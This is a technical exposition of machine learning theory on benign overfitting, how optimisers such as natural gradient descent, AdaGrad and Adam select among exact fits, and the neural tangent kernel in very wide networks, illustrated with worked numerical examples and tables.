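| Small eigenvalues | 200 of 0.005 | 10,000 of 0.0001 |
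| k*/n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| n/R_k* | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| k*/n + n/R_k* | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Excess risk from noise, Gaussian inputs | about 1.01σ² | about 0.02σ² |

The last row comes from a direct calculation rather than from the theorem. With 201 weights, fitting the noise roughly doubles the error that remains even with θ*. With 10,001 weights, it adds 2% to that error, although both models fit every noisy label and the inputs have the same total variance.

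Fitting the noise does the most damage when p is close to n, because the training inputs then have barely enough directions to fit it and the weights become very large. The error peaks there and is lower on both sides, a pattern called double descent. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) simulated a covariance of this kind with 200 examples and a varying number of weights, and the error peaked at 200 weights.

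Now let θ* be 1 in the direction of high variance and 0 elsewhere. The tail acts like a penalty of strength 1, which shrinks the learned weight to 100/101, or about 0.99. The squared error, about 0.0001, is negligible. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) derives a sharper bound on the missed signal, which gives the same figure up to a constant.

Predictions would be poor if the variances in the tail were large. If each of the 10,000 small eigenvalues were 0.1, they would sum to 1,000. The noise would still do little harm, because R₀ would be about 9,900, but the learned weight would shrink to about 0.09 and the excess risk would be about 0.83 even without noise. The tail therefore needs many directions whose total variance is small compared with n times the variance of the important directions.

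### Which covariances are benign

To study what happens as n grows, Bartlett and colleagues let the covariance change with n and scale it so that λ₁ stays at 1. They call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all tend to zero. Covariances with equal eigenvalues never satisfy all three conditions. If p is close to n, fitting the noise harms prediction, and if p is much larger than n, r₀ = p is too large and training misses most of the signal.

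The paper works out when several other patterns are benign.

| Eigenvalues | Benign when |
|---|---|
| 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), infinitely many | α = 1 and β > 1 only |
| 1/k^(1+α), infinitely many, with α depending on n | α tends to zero, but more slowly than 1/n |
| 1/k^α for k up to p, with 0 < α < 1 | p grows faster than n but slower than n^(1/(1−α)) |
| 1/k for k up to p | ln p grows faster than √n but slower than n |
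| Exponentially decaying, plus a constant s in each of p directions | p grows faster than n, and sp grows slower than n without being exponentially small |

In infinitely many dimensions, the eigenvalues must decay just fast enough to have a finite sum, so that the tail keeps a large effective rank. Eigenvalues that decay like 1/k² are not benign. Many more decay rates are benign when the dimension p is finite and grows with the sample size n. For eigenvalues of 1/√k, for example, p only has to grow faster than n and slower than n².

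The last row covers inputs that mostly vary in a few directions, with a little independent noise added to every coordinate. The right amount of added noise makes overfitting benign. Without any, overfitting is harmful because the exponentially decaying eigenvalues leave too few directions of similar variance. Bartlett and colleagues regard a large but finite number of constant or slowly decaying eigenvalues as the typical case, and suggest that this case may matter for deep networks too.

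### One solution among many

The theorem covers only the minimum-norm solution, and other exact fits can have arbitrarily large excess risk. In the example with p = 10,001, the weight in the high-variance direction could be 11 instead of 1, with the weights in the low-variance directions correcting the resulting errors on the 100 training examples. That model would also fit every label, but its excess risk would be about 100.

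Gradient descent can also reach a worse solution because of where it starts. Suppose the starting weights in this example are independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Training leaves part of these weights unchanged, and that part raises the excess risk by about τ² on average. For σ = τ = 1, this is about fifty times the increase from fitting the noise.

Interpolating solutions with norms close to the minimum have a lower worst-case error. For Gaussian inputs and any B ≥ ‖θ*‖, Koehler and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every interpolating solution of norm at most B has an expected squared error of at most about B² times the tail's total variance, divided by n. Combined with their estimate of the minimum norm, this bound recovers the main conditions of Bartlett and colleagues for benign overfitting. Doubling B quadruples the bound. In the example with σ = 1, the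 minimum-norm solution has a norm of about 10, and the worst solution with twice that norm has about four times its expected error.

However, choosing the exact fit with the smallest norm does not guarantee good predictions. It works well for p = 10,001 and badly for p = 201 because the inputs are distributed differently in the two cases. This difference cannot be inferred from zero training error.

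### Outside the original assumptions

The theorem assumes that the inputs are linear combinations of independent random variables without heavy tails, and that the expected label is a linear function of the input. Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models, but their inputs, once transformed by the network, do not have this independent structure. Bartlett and colleagues therefore say that their theorem does not apply directly even to these networks. They add that the error bound of Arora and colleagues for wide two-layer networks becomes vacuous when the labels contain independent noise.

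Later work relaxed the assumptions about the inputs. Tsigler and Bartlett drop the independence assumption for their upper bounds, but they still exclude heavy-tailed inputs and require that the tail parts of the inputs are rarely very short. They also show that the model learns nothing useful about signal in the tail, so good prediction requires θ* to lie mostly in the important directions. In some cases a negative ridge penalty improves predictions, because it cancels part of the penalty that the tail supplies. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition that allows heavy-tailed inputs.

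The assumption about the labels matters more. In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, Shamir (2022) considers inputs with a few arbitrary coordinates followed by a high-dimensional tail, and allows the expected label to be a nonlinear function of the input. In the limit, the minimum-norm solution fits the first coordinates by weighted least squares, with each example weighted by one over the squared length of its tail. These weights usually change the result unless the expected label is linear, in which case they have no effect.

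For example, suppose the only important coordinate always equals 1, so the model has to learn a single number. Half the examples have label 2 and tails of squared length 1, and the other half have label 0 and tails of squared length 4. The tails point in random directions. The best linear prediction is 1, the average label. The minimum-norm solution gives the examples with label 2 four times the weight of the others, so its estimate converges to 1.6. Adding more data from the same distribution does not correct this error, even if the dimension also grows.

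Shamir points out that an exact fit also minimises many losses at once. The best prediction is the mean label under squared error and the median under absolute error, so if the noise is skewed, the same exact fit cannot be close to optimal for both. Shamir finds that benign overfitting is easier in classification, since a prediction only needs the right sign. However, *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) suggests that it still needs a tail with a large effective rank.

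### Other norms

Some optimisers favour exact fits that are small under a different norm. The ℓₐ norm of θ is (|θ₁|^a + … + |θ_p|^a)^(1/a), which is the Euclidean norm when a = 2 and approaches the largest absolute weight as a goes to infinity. For most of these norms, the minimum-norm solution has no simple formula. Koehler and colleagues' results for general norms assume Gaussian inputs, as does *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*.

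In September 2026, Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that overfitting can be benign for every a above 1, including infinity, without Gaussian inputs. They still assume independent input coordinates without heavy tails. For a fixed number of important directions and m tail directions of variance v, their conditions are, up to logarithmic factors,

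v · m^(2/a′) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/a′, 1), where 1/a + 1/a′ = 1

Here x ≪ y means that x/y tends to zero. For a = 2 the condition becomes vm ≪ n ≪ m, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues.

Other values of a require stricter conditions on the data. With n = 100, m must be well above 1,000 for a = 1.5 and well above 10¹¹ for a = 1.1. For infinite a, m only has to be well above n, but the tail must have much less variance. With 10,000 tail directions and 100 examples, v must be far below 10⁻⁶, whereas for the Euclidean norm it only has to be far below 0.01.

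For a = 1, the outcome can depend on more than the covariance. Barzilai and Shamir construct inputs with more than 2n·2ⁿ coordinates, which are random signs scaled to a small size in the tail. For a suitable noise distribution and θ* = 0, every minimum-ℓ₁ solution has excess risk of at least σ² log n / 9 with probability at least 1/5. This lower bound grows with the amount of data. Gaussian inputs with the same covariance give benign overfitting.

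With so many coordinates, every pattern of signs across the training examples is likely to appear in the tail. The ℓ₁ norm needed to fit the errors left by the important coordinate then depends only on the largest error. Minimising the norm therefore sets the important weight to reduce that one error, which outliers in the noise can dominate. With Gaussian inputs, the norm needed depends on the sum of squared errors, as in ordinary regression.

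Barzilai and Shamir also plot three exact fits to the same 75 noisy points from a cosine curve, each using 2,000 cosine features. The ℓ₁ fit predicts clearly worse between the points than the ℓ₂ and ℓ_∞ fits.

A month later, Adamczak and colleagues published sufficient conditions for all finite a above 1 that need only some finite moments instead of light tails. For the Euclidean norm, slightly more than four finite moments of the inputs and four of the noise are enough. They also describe a 2022 result by Konstantin Donhauser and co-authors for Gaussian inputs of equal variance, with p = n² and a θ* that has a single nonzero weight. With the ℓ₁ norm, the excess risk falls only like σ²/log n, even though this norm favours solutions with few nonzero weights, like θ*. A value of a slightly above 1 brings the rate close to σ²/n because it spreads the noise over more weights.

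## How the optimiser changes the solution: Amari et al.

Plain gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution because every step is a linear combination of the training inputs. Many optimisers step in other directions. They multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, usually to speed up training:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η P ∇L(θₜ)

Amari and colleagues calculate which solution this rule converges to in overparameterised linear regression and how well the resulting model predicts. The loss has the same global minima for every P, but P determines which one training reaches.

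### The end point

Suppose P stays fixed during training and is symmetric and positive definite, so that small steps always reduce the loss. The gradient is Xᵀ times the vector of errors, so weights that start at zero always have the form PXᵀα for some vector α. If training fits the data exactly, then XPXᵀα = y. As before, this equation has exactly one solution, and hence

θ_P = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y

Mini-batches and momentum leave this end point unchanged, for the same reason as in plain gradient descent.

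The solution θ_P is the smallest exact fit if we measure size by ‖θ‖² = θᵀP⁻¹θ. Any other exact fit is θ_P + z, where Xz = 0. The cross term zᵀP⁻¹θ_P equals zᵀXᵀα = (Xz)ᵀα = 0, so the squared size of θ_P + z is that of θ_P plus that of z. When P is the identity matrix I, this reduces to the Euclidean result. A larger diagonal entry in P lengthens the steps in that weight and makes a large value of the weight add less to the squared size.

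In the running example, the input is (1, 2) and the label is 5. If P = diag(4, 1), then PXᵀ = (4, 2) and XPXᵀ = 8, so training ends at (5/8)(4, 2) = (2.5, 1.25).

| | Plain gradient descent | P = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | (1, 2) | (2.5, 1.25) |
| Prediction on (1, 2), the training input | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction on (1, 0) | 1 | 2.5 |
| θ₁² + θ₂² | 5 | 7.81 |
| θ₁²/4 + θ₂² | 4.25 | 3.125 |

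Each method ends at the solution that is smaller by its own measure. With a suitable P, which need not be diagonal, training from zero can reach any point on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5.

Plain gradient descent gives the same predictions as descent with P = diag(4, 1) if we double the first coordinate of every input. The training input becomes (2, 2), and plain descent ends at (1.25, 1.25). The old input (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and the prediction on it is 2.5. Even plain gradient descent therefore depends on the units someone chose for the inputs.

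### Natural gradient descent and the two Fisher matrices

Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in the late 1990s, uses P = F⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the model's predictions, averaged over inputs. Multiplying the gradient by its inverse shortens steps in directions that change the predictions a lot and lengthens the others.

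For linear regression with squared error, F is proportional to the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ = E[xxᵀ]. Natural gradient descent therefore finds the exact fit with the smallest average squared output over the distribution of inputs, θᵀΣθ = E[(θᵀx)²], whereas plain gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights. Changing the units of the inputs does not affect the function that natural gradient descent finds. In the running example, P = diag(4, 1) is natural gradient descent if the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1/4 and 1.

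All this assumes the population Fisher matrix, which averages over every input that could occur. In practice people often average over the n training inputs instead, which gives the sample Fisher matrix XᵀX/n. This matrix has no inverse when there are more weights than examples, so optimisers add a small multiple of the identity, called damping. Leaving out the factor n, the preconditioner is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, and it satisfies

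(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The right-hand side shows that each step is again a linear combination of training inputs. Training from zero therefore still ends at the ordinary minimum-norm solution, although the sample Fisher matrix can make training much faster. In the running example, the damped sample matrix just divides the gradient by 5 + λ.

The optimiser needs information about directions that the training inputs do not cover to reach a different solution, and unlabelled inputs can supply it. Amari and colleagues show that with N unlabelled inputs, where N exceeds the number of weights d, the resulting errors in the two parts of the risk are of order √(d/N).

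Another way to estimate the covariance is to make assumptions about the inputs. In *On Optimal Interpolation In Linear Regression*, Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021) use the graphical lasso, which assumes few direct dependencies between input coordinates. Their method used only the training data and predicted almost as well as one that used the true covariance. However, the coordinates in the main simulations were uncorrelated, which suits this assumption well.

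### Noise and signal

Amari and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of weights d grow together, with d/n tending to a constant γ above 1. They divide the excess risk into variance, which comes from fitting noise, and bias, which is the rest.

Natural gradient descent has the lowest possible variance, for a simple reason. To fit a noise vector ε, a model needs extra weights e with Xe = ε, and these raise its squared error on new inputs by eᵀΣe on average. Natural gradient descent picks the e for which this quantity is smallest. Oravkin and Rebeschini prove the result for any finite n and d, and for every way of choosing an exact fit. For Gaussian inputs the minimum is σ²n/(d − n − 1), and in the limit it becomes

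V = σ²/(γ − 1)

This is σ² when there are twice as many weights as examples and 0.1σ² when there are eleven times as many. Plain gradient descent reaches the same value only if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

The bias depends on how large the true weights are in each direction. Amari and colleagues draw these weights at random and allow their typical size to differ between directions. Among preconditioners with the same eigenvectors as Σ, the one whose eigenvalues are proportional to the mean squared true weights in the corresponding directions gives the lowest bias. Plain gradient descent therefore gives the lowest bias when the true weights have the same typical size in all directions. Natural gradient descent can give a lower bias than plain gradient descent when the true weights are larger in directions where the inputs vary less, which the paper calls a misaligned signal.

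The table shows the results of their formulas for γ = 2, where the input variance is 1 in half of the directions and 0.01 in the other half. The mean squared true weight in a direction of variance λ is proportional to λʳ. The percentages express the bias as a share of the variance of the noiseless labels.

| r | True weights | Plain descent | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger where inputs vary more | 5% | 50% |
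| 0 | Equally large everywhere | 10% | 50% |
| −1/2 | Larger where inputs vary less | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | Much larger where inputs vary less | 253% | 50% |

Natural gradient descent always misses the fraction 1 − 1/γ of the signal, because it treats all directions alike once they are rescaled to equal variance, and n examples cover only n of the d directions. In the last row, plain gradient descent does worse than a model that always predicts zero. Which method has the lower error changes at some r between −1 and 0 that depends on the covariance. For two equal groups of directions with γ = 2, the change happens at r = −1/2.

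The choice of optimiser has a large effect in the benign example from the previous section, which had 100 training examples, 10,001 weights and a signal confined to the one direction of high variance. For Gaussian inputs, natural gradient descent halves the error from noise, from about 0.02σ² to 0.01σ², but it misses 99% of the signal, so the noiseless part of the error rises from about 0.0001 to 0.99. Plain gradient descent learns the signal because the signal's direction has far more variance than the others, and natural gradient descent removes that difference.

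Labels can also depend on something a linear model cannot represent, which is called misspecification. If part of the label comes from independent features missing from the model's input, that part acts like noise, and natural gradient descent again limits the error it adds. Amari and colleagues prove this for missing linear features. They observe a similar pattern in simulations with a quadratic target, and expect it to hold more widely.

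### The best exact fit

The preconditioner with the lowest variance usually has a higher bias than necessary, so a preconditioner between the two methods can do better than both. In an example with the same two groups of directions and γ = 2, the true weights are equally large in all directions and have an average squared length of 1.

| | Plain, P = I | P = Σ^(−1/2) | Natural, P = Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
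| Bias | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.253 |
| Variance | 5.05σ² | 1.74σ² | σ² |
| Excess risk, σ² = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Excess risk, σ² = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Excess risk, σ² = 1 | 5.10 | 1.83 | 1.25 |

Oravkin and Rebeschini use this kind of covariance to show that either method can be arbitrarily worse than the best exact fit. If the larger variance stays at 1 and the smaller one tends to zero, the variance of plain descent grows without limit, while the risk of natural gradient descent stays bounded. If instead the smaller variance stays at 1 and the larger one grows, the risk of natural gradient descent grows in proportion to it, but that of plain descent grows only like its square root. (Their printed formula for the variance of plain descent is too large by σ², as the case of equal variances shows, but this does not affect either conclusion.)

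They also find the exact fit with the lowest expected risk among those that depend linearly on the labels. When the true weights are equally large in all directions, one can reach it in two stages. Ridge regression first gives the best estimate of the signal, without fitting the labels exactly. Natural gradient descent then continues from that estimate to zero loss, adding the correction that changes the predictions least. Natural gradient descent from zero weights can do arbitrarily worse, so the starting weights matter as much as the optimiser here.

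A preconditioner can only select a solution that is smallest under a quadratic measure of size. Mirror descent, a more general family of optimisers, can select the exact fit that minimises some other convex function of the weights. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) consider functions that are a sum of one term per weight, and derive a lower bound on the risk of the solution any of them selects. They assume Gaussian inputs and let n and d grow in proportion. Under an additional condition on the distribution of the true weights, they construct a function that attains the bound.

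If the true weights are Gaussian and equally large on average, the best function is quadratic after all. With the scaling used in the table, it is

Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ² / (λᵢ + c), where c = σ²/(1 − 1/γ)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in direction i. This corresponds to the preconditioner I + cΣ⁻¹, a mixture of plain and natural gradient descent. Without noise, c is zero and plain gradient descent is optimal. As the noise grows, the best choice approaches natural gradient descent. For σ² = 0.05 in the table, c is 0.1 and the preconditioner has entries of 1.1 and 11. These have the same ratio as the entries of Σ^(−1/2), so the risk of 0.17 is the lowest possible in this class. Oravkin and Rebeschini's fit lies outside the class because its measure of size can depend on the training data.

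Other distributions of the true weights favour other functions, although noise reduces the benefit. Varma and Hassibi consider a signal in which only 30% of the weights are nonzero, with inputs that vary equally in all directions. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute weights, can beat minimising the Euclidean norm when the noise has standard deviation 0.3. At 0.7 it does much worse, and minimising the Euclidean norm comes close to the lower bound. If every true weight is 1 or −1, minimising the largest absolute weight recovers the weights exactly from enough noiseless data. With noise, even at 0.3, minimising the Euclidean norm gives better predictions.

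All these comparisons concern training that continues to zero loss. Amari and colleagues prove that the variance rises throughout training, so stopping early reduces it. Early stopping can therefore favour plain gradient descent even where natural gradient descent would predict better at the end of training. Preconditioning can also be useful with early stopping because it speeds up training. In kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite set of features, they show that a mixture of the two methods reaches the best possible rate of error in order log n steps, while plain gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n.

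### Adaptive methods

The most widely used preconditioners are computed from the gradients. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. RMSProp and Adam replace the sum with a running average, and Adam adds momentum. By 2017 Adam was the default in many deep learning frameworks, mainly because it trained networks quickly.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, argue that this speed has a drawback. They prove that if some multiple of the vector sign(Xᵀy) fits the data exactly, all three methods converge to it when the weights start at zero. Every nonzero weight in that solution has the same absolute value, because sign(Xᵀy) contains only the signs of the entries of Xᵀy.

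With a single training example, the condition always holds. In the running example, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), and AdaGrad's division makes the steps in both weights equal. Training ends at (5/3, 5/3), the exact fit whose largest absolute weight is smallest, and the prediction on (1, 0) is about 1.67. This solution is also θ_P for P = diag(1, 1/2), a preconditioner that AdaGrad derives from the training example.

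Wilson and colleagues then construct a classification problem in which such solutions fail. Labels are 1 or −1, with 1 slightly more common. The first feature equals the label and the next two always equal 1. Each example labelled 1 also has one feature that occurs in no other example, and each example labelled −1 has five.

The adaptive methods give the first three features a weight of 1/4 each. A new example with label 1 then scores 3/4 and one with label −1 scores 1/4, so the model assigns both to the positive class. Its error rate on new data can be arbitrarily close to one half. Plain gradient descent gives more weight to a feature that is informative across many examples. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, it scores new positive examples at about 0.99 and new negative ones at about −0.94, so it classifies all of them correctly.

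Their experiments with networks were less clear-cut. On CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent had a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. But the adaptive methods also fitted the training data less well, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reaching a different global minimum. A parsing experiment is better evidence, because Adam had one of the best fits to the training data but the worst results on held-out data. In a language model trained on *War and Peace*, RMSProp did almost as well as stochastic gradient descent. Amari and colleagues cite later studies in which preconditioned methods predicted as well as plain ones or better, and their own analysis explains why neither pattern need hold in general.

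The constructed example depends on carefully chosen data, but Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020) show in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* that the optimiser also matters for generic data. They study networks wide enough to behave almost like linear models in their weights, with the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights replacing the input features. For one training example and small initial weights, AdaGrad approaches the solution θ_P for these features, where P depends on the size of each derivative. Plain gradient descent also fits the training label but generally approaches a different function.

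With several examples, AdaGrad's preconditioner can change by more than an overall scale factor during training. The solution then depends on the whole training path, so no single P describes it. Mini-batches alter that path, so the batch size can affect which solution an adaptive method reaches. For plain stochastic gradient descent, Nonnenmacher and colleagues prove that the batch size makes almost no difference in these wide networks if the learning rate is small enough.

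Amari et al. tested both results on networks with one or two hidden layers, trained on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 until the training error fell below 10⁻⁵. AdaGrad and Adam had clearly higher test errors than plain gradient descent. The test error depended noticeably on the batch size for AdaGrad but hardly at all for plain stochastic gradient descent. They found comparable effects in a ResNet-20 trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. These results concern squared error. In classification with cross-entropy, optimisers such as Adam and Muon can instead approach different boundaries between the classes.

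### Experiments with networks

To test their predictions beyond linear regression, Amari and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST's images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They trained a teacher network on half of each training set, then trained a student network to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the other half. This design let them control the noise and the difficulty of the target. The student had two layers of ReLU units, and they trained it with squared error, using all its examples at each step. They estimated the population Fisher matrix from up to 100,000 unlabelled images, including cropped and flipped copies.

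They varied one factor at a time, with five runs for each comparison of the two methods:

- **Label noise:** teacher and student both had 80 hidden units, and the student saw 1,024 images. As the noise in the teacher's outputs increased, both methods predicted worse, but plain descent deteriorated faster.
- **Misspecification:** the teacher was a ResNet-20, which can represent functions that the student cannot. The longer the teacher had trained, the better natural gradient descent did in comparison, and it eventually overtook plain descent.
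- **Misalignment:** the teacher was a copy of the student's initial network with its weights shifted in a chosen direction. When the shift favoured directions that have little effect on the outputs, natural gradient descent predicted better.

Two further tests agreed with the theory. Estimating the Fisher matrix from fewer unlabelled images moved the results closer to those of plain gradient descent, especially with noisy labels. At some noise levels, a preconditioner between the two methods gave a lower test error than either.

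The networks agree with the regression results in the direction of the effects, but no theorem connects the two. The student networks were small and learned from a teacher's outputs instead of the original labels. Training stopped once the loss fell below 0.2% of its initial value, so the students were close to a global minimum but not exactly at one. Amari and colleagues call the analogy behind the misalignment test "rather superficial" and report that the effect is hard to observe in practical training on real data. Their theory also assumes a preconditioner that either stays fixed or keeps the steps within the span of the training inputs, which excludes many adaptive methods.

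Another difficulty in applying the theory to natural gradient descent in networks is that the linear approximation may fail, even in a wide network. A network behaves like a linear model only while its weights stay close to where they started. In a separate test on a two-layer network, plain descent changed the weights little, while natural gradient descent changed the network's outputs little but moved the weights much further.

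## Very wide networks and their starting weights: Lee et al. and Arora et al.

Lee et al. and Arora et al. study networks so wide that plain gradient descent barely changes the individual weights. The formulas for linear regression then apply approximately, so one can calculate a trained network's predictions, and how much they vary with the random seed, without training it. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training.

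### The tangent kernel

Near the starting weights θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network's output:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + φ(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), where φ(x) = ∇f(θ₀, x)

The vector φ(x) contains the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input x. It amounts to linear regression with φ(x) in place of x and the initial output as an offset.

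Suppose the current error on a training input xᵢ is eᵢ. A gradient step on that example changes the weights by −ηeᵢφ(xᵢ), so it changes the output on any other input x by −ηeᵢK(x, xᵢ), where

K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′)

This function is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. In linear regression it is xᵀx′. In the running example, a step on (1, 2) therefore changes the prediction on (1, 0) one fifth as much as it changes the prediction on (1, 2), and does not change the prediction on (2, −1).

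In a network the slopes depend on the weights, so the kernel is random at the start and then changes during training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remarks that it "looks hopeless to work with" for these reasons. Large width removes both difficulties. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and the usual scaling:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max{0, wᵣᵀx}

If each of the m units shifts its output by about 1/√m in a direction that improves the fit, and each shift is multiplied by 1/√m, the total change is of order 1. Each unit therefore has to move less to fit the data in a wider network, so the slopes also change less. The initial kernel is also an average over m random units, so it approaches a fixed value as m grows.

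The running example shows the effect of width. Every unit starts at w = (1, 0), half with a = 1 and half with a = −1, so the initial output is zero everywhere. We then train both layers on the input (1, 2) with label 5, using very small steps. The initial kernel is 6 between (1, 2) and itself, and 2 between (1, 2) and (1, 0), so the linearised network ends up predicting 5 × 2/6 ≈ 1.667 on (1, 0).

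| Hidden units | Typical distance a unit's weights move | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.613 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.656 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.667 |

The linear model with weights starting at zero predicts 1 on the same input. The wide network also reaches the nearest solution, but it learns a different function because its features differ from the raw inputs.

### How close wide networks come to their linearisation

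For squared error and very small steps, the linearised network has an exact solution. Let K without arguments be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, K(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and f₀ the initial output. Lee and colleagues give the output after training for time t as

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (y − f₀(X))

On the training inputs, the errors shrink by the factor e^(−ηKt). As t grows, this factor vanishes and the output becomes

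f_∞(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)]

The first term is the minimum-norm solution for the features φ. The term in brackets is the part of the initial output that remains after training. It is zero on every training input and usually nonzero elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues prove that a fully connected network with any fixed number of hidden layers follows this solution when the layers are wide enough. They assume that the infinite-width kernel matrix is invertible and that the learning rate is below a threshold set by its eigenvalues. With probability close to one over the starting weights, the gap between the network's output and the linearised output on a given input stays of order 1/√m throughout training, where m is the width of the hidden layers. As the number of weights grows, the total distance they move stays bounded, so individual weights hardly move.

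In their experiments with three-hidden-layer networks trained on 128 images of handwritten digits, the kernel changed by an amount closer to 1/m than to the proven upper bound of 1/√m. A network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images, closely matched its linearisation in outputs, individual weights and loss. That network's own kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. This makes sense because, at finite width, the random starting kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√m, which is more than it changes during training.

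In their most demanding test, Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common image model, with 1,024 channels in each layer. They used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with mini-batches and momentum, and the network's outputs and accuracy still tracked those of the linearised model. But the gap between the two grows with the amount of data, so larger datasets need wider networks to keep it small. Under cross-entropy, where some outputs keep growing, the gap can become much larger late in training. Lee and colleagues also chose learning rates small enough for the continuous-time formula to hold, while practitioners often use larger ones.

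### A distribution of functions

Before training, the output of a wide network is a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, the outputs on any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. The network's mean output is zero, and its covariance C(x, x′) depends on the architecture and the size of the starting weights.

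Training preserves this property. In the infinite-width limit the kernel is the same for every seed, so the formula for f_∞(x) adds a fixed number to a fixed linear combination of initial outputs. The trained predictions are therefore normal too. If r(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹, the prediction on x has

mean r(x)y and variance C(x, x) − 2r(x)C(X, x) + r(x)C(X, X)r(x)ᵀ

The data, the architecture and the training procedure determine this distribution of functions, and the random seed determines which function from it training produces. The average of these functions over many seeds is the minimum-norm solution for the kernel.

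Lee and colleagues tested the formula on 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, that differed only in their starting weights. Throughout training, the mean and spread of the networks' predictions for inputs between two training images matched the calculated values. If only the last layer is trained, the trained networks are samples from the Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network, but training all the layers generally gives a different mean and spread.

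The size of the spread can be calculated for the running example with a very wide network with one hidden layer, as in the work of Arora and colleagues. Each aᵣ is randomly 1 or −1 and stays fixed, and the entries of each wᵣ start as independent normal draws with standard deviation κ. After training on (1, 2) with label 5, the prediction on (1, 0) has mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.61κ. About two thirds of seeds give a prediction between 0.03 and 1.26 when κ = 1, and nearly all give one within 0.02 of the mean when κ = 0.01.

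The spread disappears in the infinite-width limit if the initial output is zero on every input, because f₀ then drops out of the formula. Every seed gives the same function, K(x, X)K⁻¹y, although the trained weights still differ. In the example, this function equals 0.65 at (1, 0).

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, make the network's initial output zero in two ways. One duplicates every hidden unit and gives the copy the opposite output weight, so that each pair cancels at the start. The other permanently subtracts the initial output from the network's output. The starting weights are still random under both methods, so in a network of finite width m the kernel varies by about 1/√m between seeds, and a small spread remains.

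### Larger starting weights

The leftover initial output does more than make predictions vary, since it also adds error. Nonnenmacher and colleagues rewrite it for ReLU networks with L layers of weights, trained with plain gradient descent and squared error:

f_∞(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y + (1/L) φ(x)ᵀ(I − P)θ₀ + an error of order 1/√m

Here P projects onto the linear combinations of the training examples' feature vectors. As in linear regression, training never changes the part of the starting weights orthogonal to these vectors. That part does not depend on the labels, so there is no reason to expect it to improve predictions.

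If the biases start at zero and we multiply all the starting weights by c, the minimum-norm term stays the same because every kernel value changes by the same factor. The leftover term grows by a factor of c^L, so its contribution to the squared test error grows by a factor of c^(2L). Doubling the starting weights multiplies this contribution by 16 in a network with one hidden layer and by 64 in a network with two.

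Nonnenmacher and colleagues checked these powers on the digit images from their optimiser experiments. They used networks with one hidden layer of 4,000 units or two of 2,000, with ten random starts per setting. With small starting weights, the test error was close to that of the minimum-norm solution. With larger ones, it grew at about the predicted rate, although the training error was equally low. The size of the starting weights also affected the test error of their ResNet-20, which the theory's assumptions don't cover.

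To fix this, they suggest retraining from the same random draw with successively smaller starting weights until the error on held-out data stops falling. Very small starting weights make the gradients tiny and training slow, and require a wider network for the theory to hold.

Large starting weights can hurt generalisation even when the network's initial output is zero. Chizat and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples from a target network with three, and paired the units so that the initial output was zero. The test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it reached that of the linearised model. With large starting weights, the network could fit the data by changing its weights only slightly relative to their size, so its units never turned towards the three directions that determine the target's output.

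### Training speed and test error from the data: Arora et al.

Arora and colleagues use the kernel to explain two of the observations of Zhang and colleagues, that networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones and that only the true labels lead to good predictions. They study the network with fixed output weights described above. For inputs of length 1, its infinite-width kernel matrix has the entries

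H∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢᵀxⱼ)) / (2π)

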